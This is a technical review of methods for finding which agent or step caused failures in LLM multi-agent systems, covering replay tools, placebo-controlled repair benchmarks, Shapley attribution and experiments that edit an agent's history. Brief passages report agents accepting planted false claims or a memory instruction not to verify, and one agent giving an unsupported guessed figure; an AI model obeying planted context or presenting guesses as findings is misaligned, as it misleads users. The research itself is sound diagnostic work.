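SymTrace, a replay tool built by Luan and colleagues, restarts the system and intercepts each model or tool request made before the chosen step. If the request matches the record, SymTrace returns the recorded response; otherwise, it stops the replay. Everything from the chosen step onwards runs live. Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems working on web tasks, using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0.

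The restored part matched the record every time, but an LLM judge found that the original failure recurred in only 81% of replays, compared with 68% of runs started from scratch. In 71% of the cases, the replay reused just two or three recorded events, which left most of the run to chance. The advantage over a fresh start was about 10 percentage points for those short replays and 26 points for replays that reused at least nine events. Outside services added further variation. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but returned an error to the same request during the replay.

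They also restarted the failed tasks up to three times without any guidance, which succeeded in 6.90% of cases. Canale and Soulis cite this figure, which is the baseline, not SymTrace's own repair rate. The success rate was 4.29% when the system reflected on its answer and 3.73% with an added critic.

Some of these successes were plainly luck. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. None of the attempts found the data, but one restart produced the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that the figure relied on general historical patterns.

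A successful run can also fail by chance when it is restarted. When the researchers restarted 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed restart. A system this unstable will sometimes succeed after a repair that had no effect.

Luan and colleagues' best method repaired 20.15% of the failures in a single attempt. It looks for a step with visible symptoms, such as repeated actions or a violated instruction, and replays the run from there with advice about the symptom. Replays from a random step without such advice succeeded 3.73% of the time, so the method seems to do much more than just try again. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could come from the choice of step, the advice or both. Separating the two would require replays from the same step without the advice.

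### The paired placebo

ReplayRCA, the benchmark that Canale and Soulis published in October 2026, includes a control of this kind. A model reads another agent's failed run and proposes a step $t$ and a replacement action $a'$. Software restores the state before that step, checking that every earlier tool result is byte-identical to the original. It then executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue $k = 5$ times. The paired placebo is the same procedure with the original action $a_t$ kept in place. If $m(a)$ is the number of continuations that succeed after action $a$ at step $t$, the score in percentage points is

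$$100 \times \frac{m(a') - m(a_t)}{k}$$

For the price run, the average scores would match the differences found earlier, which were 30 points for correcting the searcher and 100 for correcting the checker.

The placebo removes the effects of restarting the agent and of lucky draws, but it can't reveal a bad restoration, because both sets of continuations start from the same restored state. If the shop had changed its website since the original run, both sets would run on the new version. The difference between them would be a fair estimate of the correction's effect on today's website, but it might be a poor guide to the original failure. So a replay study needs a fidelity check as well as a placebo.

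Five continuations also give only a rough estimate. If the correction and the placebo each have a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is about 32 percentage points. In one benchmark run, the result varied between neighbouring steps. Nine of the 13 models tested corrected an email at step 43, and at least four of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo continuations did, so the correction scored −60.

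All the failures come from small models working in a simulated back office of an online shop, where restoring the state undoes any refund. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and at most one in five replays from the first irreversible action succeeded. These criteria left 62 failures, 41 of them by a single model. They make the test cleaner but exclude intermittent failures, which seem common in the systems that Luan and colleagues studied.

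Even these stable failures often disappeared in replays from other points. When the software picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, presumably because many of the chosen steps came before the agent had done anything irreversible. A diagnosis that changed nothing would therefore have scored 27.7 points without the placebo, but the random replays scored −0.6 with it.

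Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised its setting.

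GPT-6.1 Sol scored 17.1 points lower when it had to act at the last step, even though choosing that step can score well against labels. When models chose the last step themselves, however, 90% of the continuations succeeded, because in those runs the agent had only left out an action at the end. A model that diagnoses failures well after the fact may not be as good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene during the run, although the other three models tested both ways showed no significant gap.

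Five of the failures remained unrepaired in every continuation by every model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single replacement can't correct. The other results fit this explanation. The models averaged 13 points on 13 runs whose final state contained at least three kinds of error, and 74 points on 12 runs that lacked only a refund and a proper email.

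## Dividing responsibility among agents and steps with Shapley values

When a failure took two mistakes, the measured effect of one depends on whether the other is left in place. In the price run, the searcher's error raises the failure rate by 70 percentage points if the checker's lapse stays in place, but by only 21 if the checker runs again. The Shapley value averages the two figures. Ma and colleagues estimate Shapley values from logs but don't specify the payoff, whereas Shah's Causal Agent Replay gets its payoffs from reruns.

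### Four coalitions

In Shah's method, a coalition's payoff is the probability of failure when its steps stay as recorded and the model redraws the rest. The searcher and the checker form four coalitions:

| Steps kept as recorded | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| searcher only | 0.30 |
| checker only | 0.30 |
| both | 1 |

The searcher is equally likely to come before or after the checker, so its share is

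$$\phi_{\text{searcher}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.30) = 0.455$$

The checker gets 0.455 by the same sum. The writer gets 0 because it copies whatever it receives, so redrawing its step never changes the answer. The shares add up to 0.91. No step gets the remaining 0.09, which is how often the system still fails when every step is redrawn.

Shah's artificial test of two joint failures uses the same numbers. The tool estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps. Its total was 0.909, compared with the exact value of 0.91. The first two shares add up to 0.89, so the third must be about 0.02, which is probably sampling noise.

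### Sampling the orders

With 50 steps there are about $10^{15}$ coalitions, so the tool estimates the shares from random orders:

1. Draw a random order of the steps.
2. Redraw every step, run the system $K$ times and record the failure rate.
3. Put the first step in the order back to its recorded action, redraw the rest and measure the failure rate again. The change is that step's contribution in this order.
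4. Continue until every step is back to its recorded action.
5. Do the same with the order reversed, then with new orders, and average each step's contributions.

The reversal in the fifth stage reduces noise because a step that comes early in one order comes late in the other. In the price run, with exact failure rates, one order gives the searcher 0.21 and the checker 0.70, and the reverse order swaps the figures. Averaging this single pair of orders therefore gives the right answer. Longer runs with more complicated interactions need many pairs.

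Shah remeasures a coalition's failure rate each time the coalition comes up. Reusing the first measurement would take less computation, but any error in it would then enter every average, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow. The tool also evaluates each order to the end. Stopping once the failure rate is close to its final value is a common shortcut, but it can miss a step that matters late in the order.

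The near-equal split between the first two steps is better evidence of the tool's accuracy than the total of 0.909. In any order, the contributions add up to the failure rate with everything kept minus the failure rate with everything redrawn, regardless of how that order divides the total among the steps. The total therefore shows only that the tool measured a failure rate of about 9% for fresh runs.

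The method requires a lot of computation. For a 50-step run, 100 orders with 20 reruns per coalition would take about 2.55 million new actions, a hundred times as many as redrawing one step at a time. Shah lets the developer limit the computation, but a lower limit widens the intervals.

### Three rules for one run

The price run now has three answers to the question of which step caused the failure:

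| Rule | Answer | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | searcher, step 1 | the first mistake whose correction would have fixed the answer |
| Point of commitment | checker, step 2 | the last step at which another draw could have saved the run |
| Shapley value | searcher and checker equally | how much each recorded action raised the risk of failure, averaged over orders |

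All three answers are correct by their own definitions, but they suit different repairs. A developer improving the search would start from the first answer, and one adding a last safeguard before the reply is sent would start from the second. The Shapley value is useful for deciding how to divide effort, but it fits badly with benchmarks that accept only one step. A program that had to name a single step from Shah's estimates would choose the second step, based on a difference of 0.01 that is due to chance.

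The equal split also depends on how often each agent errs. Let $p$ be the searcher's error rate and $q$ the checker's. In a run where both erred, the searcher's share is

$$\phi_{\text{searcher}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(q - pq) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p)$$

If the searcher errs 90% of the time and the checker 10%, the searcher's Shapley value is 0.055 and the checker's is 0.855. A searcher that returned an outdated price every time would have a value of zero, so resampling still misses errors that happen in every run, even after averaging over coalitions.

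### Recorded words in a changed run

Some coalitions keep a late step while redrawing an earlier one, so a recorded message can end up replying to something that nobody said. The writer's share of 0 assumes that keeping its step in these cases means keeping its habit of copying. Under Shah's definition, a kept step instead repeats its recorded action, which for the writer is a sentence containing the outdated price. The answer is then wrong whatever the searcher and the checker do, so the writer's share rises to 0.537 and the other two get 0.187 each.

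The same thing happens in Shah's refund example. If the recorded refund call stays, the money moves even when the agent has decided against a refund. The decision and the call would then get equal shares, although Shah calls blaming the call a category error. The artificial model doesn't test for this problem, because its third step has no effect on the outcome. A developer could avoid the problem by excluding steps that only carry out an earlier decision, but someone has to identify them first.

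*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) fixes every action in advance. In its simulations of an economy, a stock market and a social network, 10 or 20 LLM agents act until a measure of risk, such as market volatility, crosses a threshold. Each action is a player, so a typical run has about 270 to 410 players. The method keeps the actions in a coalition as recorded and replaces each of the others with an action that an expert marked as safe. A fault that occurs every time can therefore receive a share of the responsibility, because the safe action differs from it. Fixing the actions also means that the calculation needs no new ones from the language model, but it leaves out how agents would have reacted to the replacements. For example, a trader who sold in a panic still sells even when the price fall that caused the panic has disappeared.

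Tang and colleagues checked their sampling on small systems with 20 actions, for which they could evaluate all of the roughly one million coalitions. With 1,000 samples, the estimates nearly matched the exact values. The full simulations have more than ten times as many actions, so the check doesn't show that 1,000 samples are enough for them.

They also deleted the three or ten actions with the highest scores and measured how far the risk fell. Shapley scores beat four other ways of choosing the actions in 24 of 30 comparisons. For GPT-4o mini in the economic simulation, deleting the top three lowered the risk by 36%, compared with 5% for the best alternative. With Qwen-Plus, however, deleting the top three raised the risk by 32%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have identical market results for deleting three actions under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

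Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, based on the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores, which was often above 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when all the scores are the same size and approaches 1 when one agent has nearly all the risk. But scores drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero would also give about 0.4. The coefficients for the economic simulation, 0.46 to 0.61, are above that level, but those for the social network, 0.33 to 0.40, are not.

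### What it means to remove an agent

When the players are whole agents, the payoff is usually the success rate over many tasks. The shares then show how much each agent contributes to the system in general, which may have little to do with why one run failed. They also depend on what happens to an agent outside the coalition. For the price system, we could delete the agent, or we could ask what it would gain from a better model that never errs:

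| Change to an agent | Searcher | Checker | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Give it a model that never errs | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |

The system can't find a price without the searcher or produce an answer without the writer, so deleting agents makes both look essential. It still succeeds 70% of the time without the checker. The writer's large Shapley share doesn't show whether the writer needs repair, and replacing it with a better model would not improve the results.

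Silencing an agent, by telling the others to ignore what it said, also differs because the agent's influence on the earlier conversation remains. For example, if the checker has already replaced an outdated price, telling the writer to ignore the searcher leaves the current price in the checker's message.

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to measure an agent's importance: deleting the agent, having an LLM judge imagine its absence, swapping its model for GPT-OSS-120B, and giving it an automatically improved prompt. The tests used groups of four to six GPT-5.4 agents that crafted items in a game based on Minecraft, did office tasks, answered research questions from a fixed set of documents, or solved programming problems. In crafting groups where an orchestrator handled all communication, deletion assigned most of the importance to a few agents, while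 swapping models spread it almost evenly.

A group of agents may stop working when its orchestrator is removed, and some earlier methods give any coalition without an orchestrator a payoff of zero. Lu and colleagues object that this confuses an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Swapping an agent's model avoids the problem because it keeps every role filled. But the result depends on the replacement, so it measures the difference between two models in that role.

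*Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShapleyFlow, a method whose players are upgrades of this kind, each replacing the model for one part of a workflow, such as planning, reasoning, action or reflection. Four parts give $2^4 = 16$ combinations of original and upgraded models, few enough to test them all. The researchers used nine models and more than 1,500 tasks, and report that the configurations ShapleyFlow recommended did better than strong systems that used one model throughout. These shares help decide where to spend money on a better model, but they can't identify a fault that occurs with both the original and upgraded models, such as one caused by a missing tool.

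*AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the same calculation to a single agent, with the agent's tools as the players. It also samples coalitions, and its scores separated relevant tools from irrelevant ones in tests on API-Bank, a collection of tool-use tasks.

### Leaving out one agent at a time

The cheapest alternative to the Shapley value is to change one agent and leave the others alone. For five agents, this leave-one-out method needs six configurations, including the original, compared with 32 for an exact Shapley value. If $\nu(S)$ is the success rate after changing the agents in $S$, agent $i$'s score is

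$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = \nu(\{i\}) - \nu(\varnothing)$$

Lu and colleagues found that the method used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that use many coalitions. Its average rank correlation with Shapley values was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how they changed the agents. Changing the top-ranked agents worked about equally well whichever method produced the ranking.

This agreement is strongest when one agent is essential, such as the only agent that can edit the code. When the researchers kept the essential agent in every coalition and ranked the rest, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average. Leaving out one agent at a time can therefore identify an essential agent with little computation, although a developer may already know which agent that is.

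Measuring an agent's importance by removing it works poorly when agents duplicate one another. On the office tasks, two agents had the same role and tools, so removing either changed little, and both looked unimportant. Shapley values also include what each agent contributes when the other is absent. The correlation between the removal scores and Shapley values on these tasks was only 0.10 to 0.50.

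In the systems Lu and colleagues studied, how they changed an agent mattered more than whether they restricted the coalitions to plausible ones. They tried Owen values, which bring agents in by predefined groups, and Myerson values, which value a coalition by adding up the values of the parts whose members can communicate. The resulting rankings usually agreed closely with the ordinary Shapley ranking, with average correlations of 0.76 to 1.

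The choice of change also matters for repair. Lu and colleagues compared an earlier method, which used deletion to decide whose prompt to improve, with scores based on the effect of the improved prompts themselves. When they improved only the top-ranked agent, average success was 44.2% with the earlier method and 48.0% with the leave-one-out version of their scores. However, an optimizer had already rewritten every agent's prompt before they computed the scores, so a developer could use them to decide which rewrites to keep, but not which agents to work on first.

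An agent's rank also depends on what is measured. In a medical system, Lu and colleagues found that replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but gave the largest improvement in a score for ethical reasoning. The ranking of agents by accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking by ethics.

### Asking a judge to imagine the absence

Having an LLM predict what would happen without an agent avoids the reruns, and on the crafting tasks it used about a fifth as many tokens as deletion. Lu and colleagues compared the predictions with actual results for every coalition. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the predicted success rates were further from the measured ones than a constant guess at their average, whether or not the group had an orchestrator. The smaller GPT-5-mini did better in groups without an orchestrator, but no judge beat the constant guess in groups that had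 one.

The judges were wrong on 30% to 52% of the individual crafting tasks, usually because they expected a group with some agents removed to succeed when it failed. They still ranked the coalitions moderately well when all communication went through an orchestrator, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. The correlations were close to zero when the other agents could also talk to each other directly. The prompts in A2P and DCFA rely on similar predictions. These methods have the model predict a run with one corrected action rather than a run without an agent, but the model must still guess how the remaining agents would respond.

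A workshop paper with nearly the same title, *Agent That Matters*, appears to be an earlier stage of the same research. It studied MetaGPT, which divides programming among agents with roles such as Product Manager and QA Engineer. The Product Manager was a veto player, meaning that coalitions without it achieved nothing, while the QA Engineer had little effect or even a negative one. Both papers found that leaving out one agent at a time was a good substitute for Shapley values in hierarchical groups, and that imagined removal was a poor substitute for deletion. However, *Agent That Matters* reports that imagined removal used significantly more tokens, while Lu and colleagues found that it used far fewer. The difference may come from the implementation, since asking every agent to reconsider its answer takes more calls than asking one judge.

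### Tracing support through a single log

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also avoid reruns, but they ask the LLM an easier question. The model doesn't predict what would happen without an agent. It reads where each piece of the answer came from:

1. A grading rubric gives a weight to each thing the answer should or shouldn't contain.
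2. For each rubric item found in the answer, an LLM traces the supporting statements back through the log and records which agent made each link.
3. Software collects the sets of agents that were sufficient to support the item, and drops any set that contains a smaller sufficient one. This is called Boolean absorption.
4. It divides the item's weight by the Shapley rule, treating a coalition as successful if it contains one of the remaining sets.

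To divide the weight, the software writes support as a sum of products. Suppose two searchers both report the current price and the writer uses it. With $x_i = 1$ if agent $i$ is present, the support for the price is

$$f = x_W x_1 + x_W x_2 - x_W x_1 x_2$$

The members of each product share its coefficient equally, so the writer gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each searcher gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Jiang and colleagues call the result a Semantic Shapley Value.

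The formula assumes that the writer would have used the price from either searcher alone. The log contains no such case, so the LLM has to supply that assumption. Jiang and colleagues suppose that a model can recognize simple local relations of this kind without testing each one separately. They claim only that a given graph determines the shares uniquely, not that a log has one true graph.

By their theorem, these shares equal the classical Shapley values when an agent's effect depends only on which agents are present, the log shows everything relevant, and no agent masks another or depends on the order. The first experiment meets these conditions by design. Three agents worked separately on parts of a medical question, and the system combined their answers. On 50 questions, the semantic shares had a rank correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leaving out one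 agent at a time and 0.48 for a judge that assigned the shares directly. The method needed one pass instead of one for each of seven coalitions, which saved 86% of the calls.

The result shows that a model can trace sources well when agents don't respond to one another. It doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, whose judges had to predict behaviour in groups that did interact. The second experiment used four workflows with several roles, which are closer to an ordinary system. Across these workflows, the shares had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the loss in score when the researchers inserted moderate or strong false statements into an agent's output. The correlation was 0.81 when they removed an agent instead. Some agents contributed little content but could still make the whole system fail when corrupted.

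In the price run, an agent's responsibility for the error can differ from its contribution to the answer's content. Suppose the rubric deducts points for an outdated price, and the writer read messages from both the searcher and the checker. Two sets of agents support the wrong price: the searcher and the writer, and all three agents, since the checker passed the price on. Absorption drops the larger set, so the searcher and the writer split the blame and the checker gets none. A skipped check adds nothing to the answer, so tracing the answer's content won't find it. Jiang and colleagues report related errors in their cases, including wrong signs on rubric items that deduct points and uneven penalties when several agents jointly failed a requirement.

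### Shapley values on a structural causal model

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, define Shapley values for a single past event, using Pearl's counterfactuals. Let $u$ be the background values of the run we want to explain and $u'$ those of another run drawn at random. The natural total effect of a set of variables $Z$ is

$$\mathrm{NTE}(Z, Y \mid u) = Y(u) - \mathbb{E}_{u'}\bigl[Y_{Z(u')}(u)\bigr]$$

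To compute the second term, we start from the original run, set the variables in $Z$ to their values in the other run, and recompute everything else using the original run's random draws. The counterfactual Shapley value of a variable is the average increase in this effect when we add the variable to $Z$, over all orders of adding the variables.

In the price run, giving the searcher's variable a value from another run prevents the failure 70% of the time, so the searcher's effect is 0.7. The checker's effect is also 0.7, and changing both variables has an effect of 0.91. Each agent therefore gets ½(0.7) + ½(0.91 − 0.7) = 0.455, as in Shah's method. The two methods agree here because neither agent's chance of error depends on the other's message. They could differ if the checker were more careless after a confident message, because Shah's method would give the checker new random draws, while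 the counterfactual version would keep the original ones.

The shares still depend on which variables we include. If we add the writer's text as a third variable, it gets 0.37 and the other two get 0.27 each, because a sentence from another run would usually contain the right price.

Lee and colleagues propose three tests of such an explanation. A variable that couldn't have affected the outcome, given what we observed, should get a share of zero. The method should also give a nonzero share wherever any method that passes the first test does. A cause should count for more if it was unusual. They prove that counterfactual Shapley values pass all three tests, though the second can fail in cases that have probability zero.

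The first test rules out giving a share to a feature that could not have affected the result, as their experiment with coloured digits shows. A classifier had learned to use colour as well as shape, but every zero was white, so changing a zero's hue could not have affected its classification. Shapley values based on ordinary interventions, which average over all images, still gave hue a share in the classification of zeros. With counterfactual Shapley values, the range for hue's share included 0.

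People also prefer unusual causes, so they leave out oxygen when they explain a fire. But this preference would assign no responsibility to a searcher that always returns an outdated price, since an error that happens in every run is normal for that system. An explanation that suits a listener who knows how the system usually behaves may therefore be wrong for a developer who wants to change that behaviour. Lee and colleagues tested classifiers, not LLM agents, and note that the quantities are hard to compute and to identify from data. For agents, we would again need the random draws that are missing from the log.

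### Equal shares, different repairs

A fair division can hide what a developer most needs to know. The shares are equal both in the price run, where correcting either mistake fixes the answer, and in the delivery example, where both need correcting. Nashed and colleagues' responsibility scores separate the two runs, and so do the coalition values behind the Shapley shares. If each searcher in the delivery example errs 30% of the time, the failure rates are:

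| Kept as recorded | Price run | Delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| neither mistake | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| only the first | 0.30 | 1 |
| only the second | 0.30 | 1 |
| both mistakes | 1 | 1 |

The two cases differ in the interaction between the mistakes, which is the failure rate with both mistakes, minus the rates with each alone, plus the rate with neither. It is +0.49 in the price run, where the mistakes do harm only together, and −0.49 in the delivery example, where either one alone is enough to cause failure.

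Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, measures interactions in a similar way. The method is for agents trained by reinforcement learning, not LLM agents. It learns a structural causal model from recorded behaviour, simulates replacing an agent with a baseline policy, and takes the change in outcome as that agent's effect $\phi_i$. Shapley values are an optional extra. For a pair of agents, the synergy score is

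$$\sigma_{ij} = Y(\text{all}) - Y(\text{all except } i, j) - \phi_i - \phi_j$$

The formula's signs mean the opposite of Weinberg's interpretation, which treats a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. If two agents are both necessary for an outcome of 1, removing either or both lowers the outcome to 0, so the score is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. If either agent is enough on its own, the score is +1. A developer who used the published labels would mistake cooperating agents for interfering or redundant ones, and redundant agents for cooperating ones.

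The method is fast, averaging 0.79 seconds per dataset in tests totalling 90 episodes. That speed depends on having a learned model to simulate. A similar model for LLM agents would have to predict how each agent responds to free text.

Equal shares needn't mean equal responsibility, even when the interaction is reported alongside them. The symmetry axiom compares two players only by their effect on the payoff. The checker's instructions require it to catch outdated prices, but the coalition values don't include those instructions.

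## Explaining why an agent acted as it did

In the price run, the checker helped cause the wrong answer by skipping its check, but a developer who knows this still doesn't know why the checker skipped it. The searcher may have called the price "verified" in its message, or the instructions may have made the check sound optional.

A developer can find the cause of a failure by changing an action and seeing whether the run still fails. Finding the reason for an action is similar, except that the developer changes something the agent had read and sees whether the agent still takes the action. Suppose we restore the price run to the point just before the checker's step, then sample the checker's action 100 times with the searcher's message as recorded and 100 times with the word "verified" removed. If the checker skips its check 60 times with the original message and 10 times with the edited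 one, the word raises the chance of a skipped check by 50 percentage points. We can measure this without running the writer.

An agent can act for the same reason in a run that succeeds. If the searcher had found the current price and called it verified, the checker would often have skipped its check, and the answer would still have been right. Developers can therefore look for reasons in successful runs too, and may find a faulty pattern before it causes a failure.

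A2P also has a model write down a hidden reason for each suspect action, but nobody tests whether the agent would have acted differently without that reason. Editing the history is a way to test this.

### Four edits to an agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four ways to edit what an agent has read. In each, the researcher restores a run to some step, changes only the history, and lets the same model continue. Applied to the checker, they would be:

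| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | correct the outdated price in the searcher's message | whether the checker reacts to the error |
| Same text, another source | present the searcher's message, word for word, as a tool result | whether the checker trusts some sources more than others |
| Harmless text of equal length | replace the earlier messages with neutral text that is just as long | whether the content of the messages matters, or only their length |
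| Inserted error | put an outdated price into a run that had the current one | whether the error is enough to change what the checker does |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite earlier experiments of each kind. Sinha and colleagues gave models histories with different proportions of errors and measured their performance at the hundredth turn. Min and colleagues took 590 points at which software had condensed an agent's history, and compared how the agent continued from the new summary with how it continued from a less condensed version.

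### When the history changes but the world doesn't

Let $x$ be the state of the environment and the running program, $h$ the recorded history and $h'$ the edited one. The effect of the edit on an action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid do(h'), x) - P(a \mid do(h), x)$$

Because $x$ is the same in both terms, the difference measures only the effect of what the agent reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect. It excludes any effect an earlier mistake had by changing files, databases or anything else outside the text.

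This can produce situations that would not occur in a real run. Suppose the searcher also saved the outdated price in a shared file. If we correct its message but not the file, the checker may open the file, notice that the two prices disagree, and look up the date. We might conclude that the checker works properly when the searcher does, although our edit created the disagreement. To measure the whole effect of the searcher's mistake, we would have to restart the run before the search, or correct both the message and the file.

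An agent's earlier actions can have a large effect on its later ones through the changes they make to the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same program, one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier changes. Correcting only the agents' record of what they had done would have left the faulty code in place.

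### The same wrong claim from another source

An agent may accept a claim because of where it seems to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with single models on arithmetic and logic problems. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own written reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either with no further input (the baseline) or with an exact copy of the claim labelled as a user's message, a tool result or an entry in its memory.

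The table gives the percentage of 30 tasks in which the model explicitly rejected the claim:

| Model and task | Request only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
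| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 23 to 93 percentage points, which were significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. These figures are for the most effective label in each combination, and other labels sometimes had almost no effect. They also chose only tasks the model had already failed, which left more room for improvement than a developer would find in ordinary use.

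The experiment copied the claim to another source and left the original in the model's reasoning, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it as moving the claim. A second copy might help simply by drawing attention to the error. Chen and colleagues checked this by placing the copy inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points. Labelling the copy as memory raised the rate by a further 46.7 points. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-72B, putting the copy in brackets or under a plain heading gave correction rates of 33% to 40%, compared with 70% for the memory label. So part of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and more came from the label.

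The label affected how often models objected to the claim, but the share of correct final answers didn't change significantly. Models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the error. Failing to mention errors would still matter for a checker, which has to report them to others.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that the label matters but doesn't establish why. They suggest that training teaches models to respond to what others say, but not to treat their own reasoning as something they can reject. They didn't vary the training, and a classifier using the model's internal activity couldn't predict which claims the model would correct.

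Instructions can also override the label. Qwen2.5-72B normally adopted a wrong claim from its memory in 3.3% of tasks, but it did so in 70% when a sentence told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A developer whose checker accepts bad prices should therefore look for such a sentence before blaming the source of the message.

### Inventing a cooperative past

A long history may change an agent's behaviour through its content or its length. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in repeated games where players do well by cooperating but can gain by betraying each other. In each game, copies of one model played up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see. Showing more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

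In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues then kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. Llama-3.3-70B had cooperated 6.9% of the time with its real history and, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, cooperated 97.4% of the time with the invented one. A long history alone evidently doesn't prevent cooperation.

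The result is weaker evidence about what in the old history discouraged cooperation. The invented rounds were examples of good behaviour, so the model may have just continued the pattern. Using neutral text of the same length instead would show the effect of removing the betrayals without adding anything that encourages cooperation. The players also shared one record of the game, so the increase in cooperation probably includes each player's response to the other's better behaviour. To isolate one player's reasons, we would have to edit only that player's history and look at its next move.

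Removing the model's written reasoning had a similar effect. With 80 real rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave its decision without writing out its reasoning first. Low cooperation thus required both the real history and the written reasoning, much as the wrong price required two mistakes. An experimenter who varied only one of these would blame that one alone.

Liu and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the wording of the models' reasoning. As the visible history grew, words about cooperation became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. To test whether the style of reasoning affected behaviour, they trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But 98% of the reasoning that passed their filter for this style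 had ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to consider future rounds.

These results also suggest caution in inferring an agent's reasons from its log. Some models mentioned past betrayals in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated most of the time. If a model mentioned past betrayals and then betrayed another agent, a reader might conclude that those betrayals were the reason, even though models often mentioned them before cooperating.

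### Hiding one agent from the final summary

A developer can also ask which agents' results shaped a final report. Slany, Amling and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, propose a method for financial audits, where several agents store their results in a database and a language model summarises them. The method produces one summary $v$ from all the results and another, $v_{\setminus i}$, with agent $i$'s results hidden. The agent's importance is

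$$1 - \mathrm{similarity}(v, v_{\setminus i})$$

If the summary hardly changes, the agent gets a score near 0. This is a leave-one-out test of the summarising step. The other agents don't run again, so any influence the hidden agent had on their results remains.

The scores depend on how much the summary's meaning appears to change, which can differ from how much the change matters. In an example about a researcher's publications, hiding the publication gave a score of 0.40. Hiding the researcher gave 0.05, even though the resulting summary left out whose work it was.

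Slany and colleagues tested the method on predictions of returns for 100 companies and their industries. Hiding relevant results raised the scores, as it should. But telling the model to focus on the industry only partly shifted importance to the agent responsible for the industry. The separate scores also didn't add up to the effect of hiding everything.

### Finding patterns in logs

Log-based explanations don't require rerunning the agent. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared them with feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They first used two feature-attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to explain how a classifier sorted job advertisements. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model around one prediction. The methods' rankings of important words were fairly stable when the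 data changed slightly.

Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 read the log of each agent run and mark six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. GPT-5 wasn't told whether the run had succeeded. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, it marked the agent as having lost track in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. On a set of web tasks, it marked this problem slightly more often in successful runs, but only two of the 33 web runs had succeeded.

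Chaduvula and colleagues then used SHAP to find which marks best predicted success on the airline tasks. This gave a ranking for the whole set of runs, whereas the marks identified specific problems in individual runs. They conclude that developers need the log to diagnose a failure and can use feature attribution to summarise many diagnoses. That seems reasonable, but they didn't compare either kind of explanation with a known cause.

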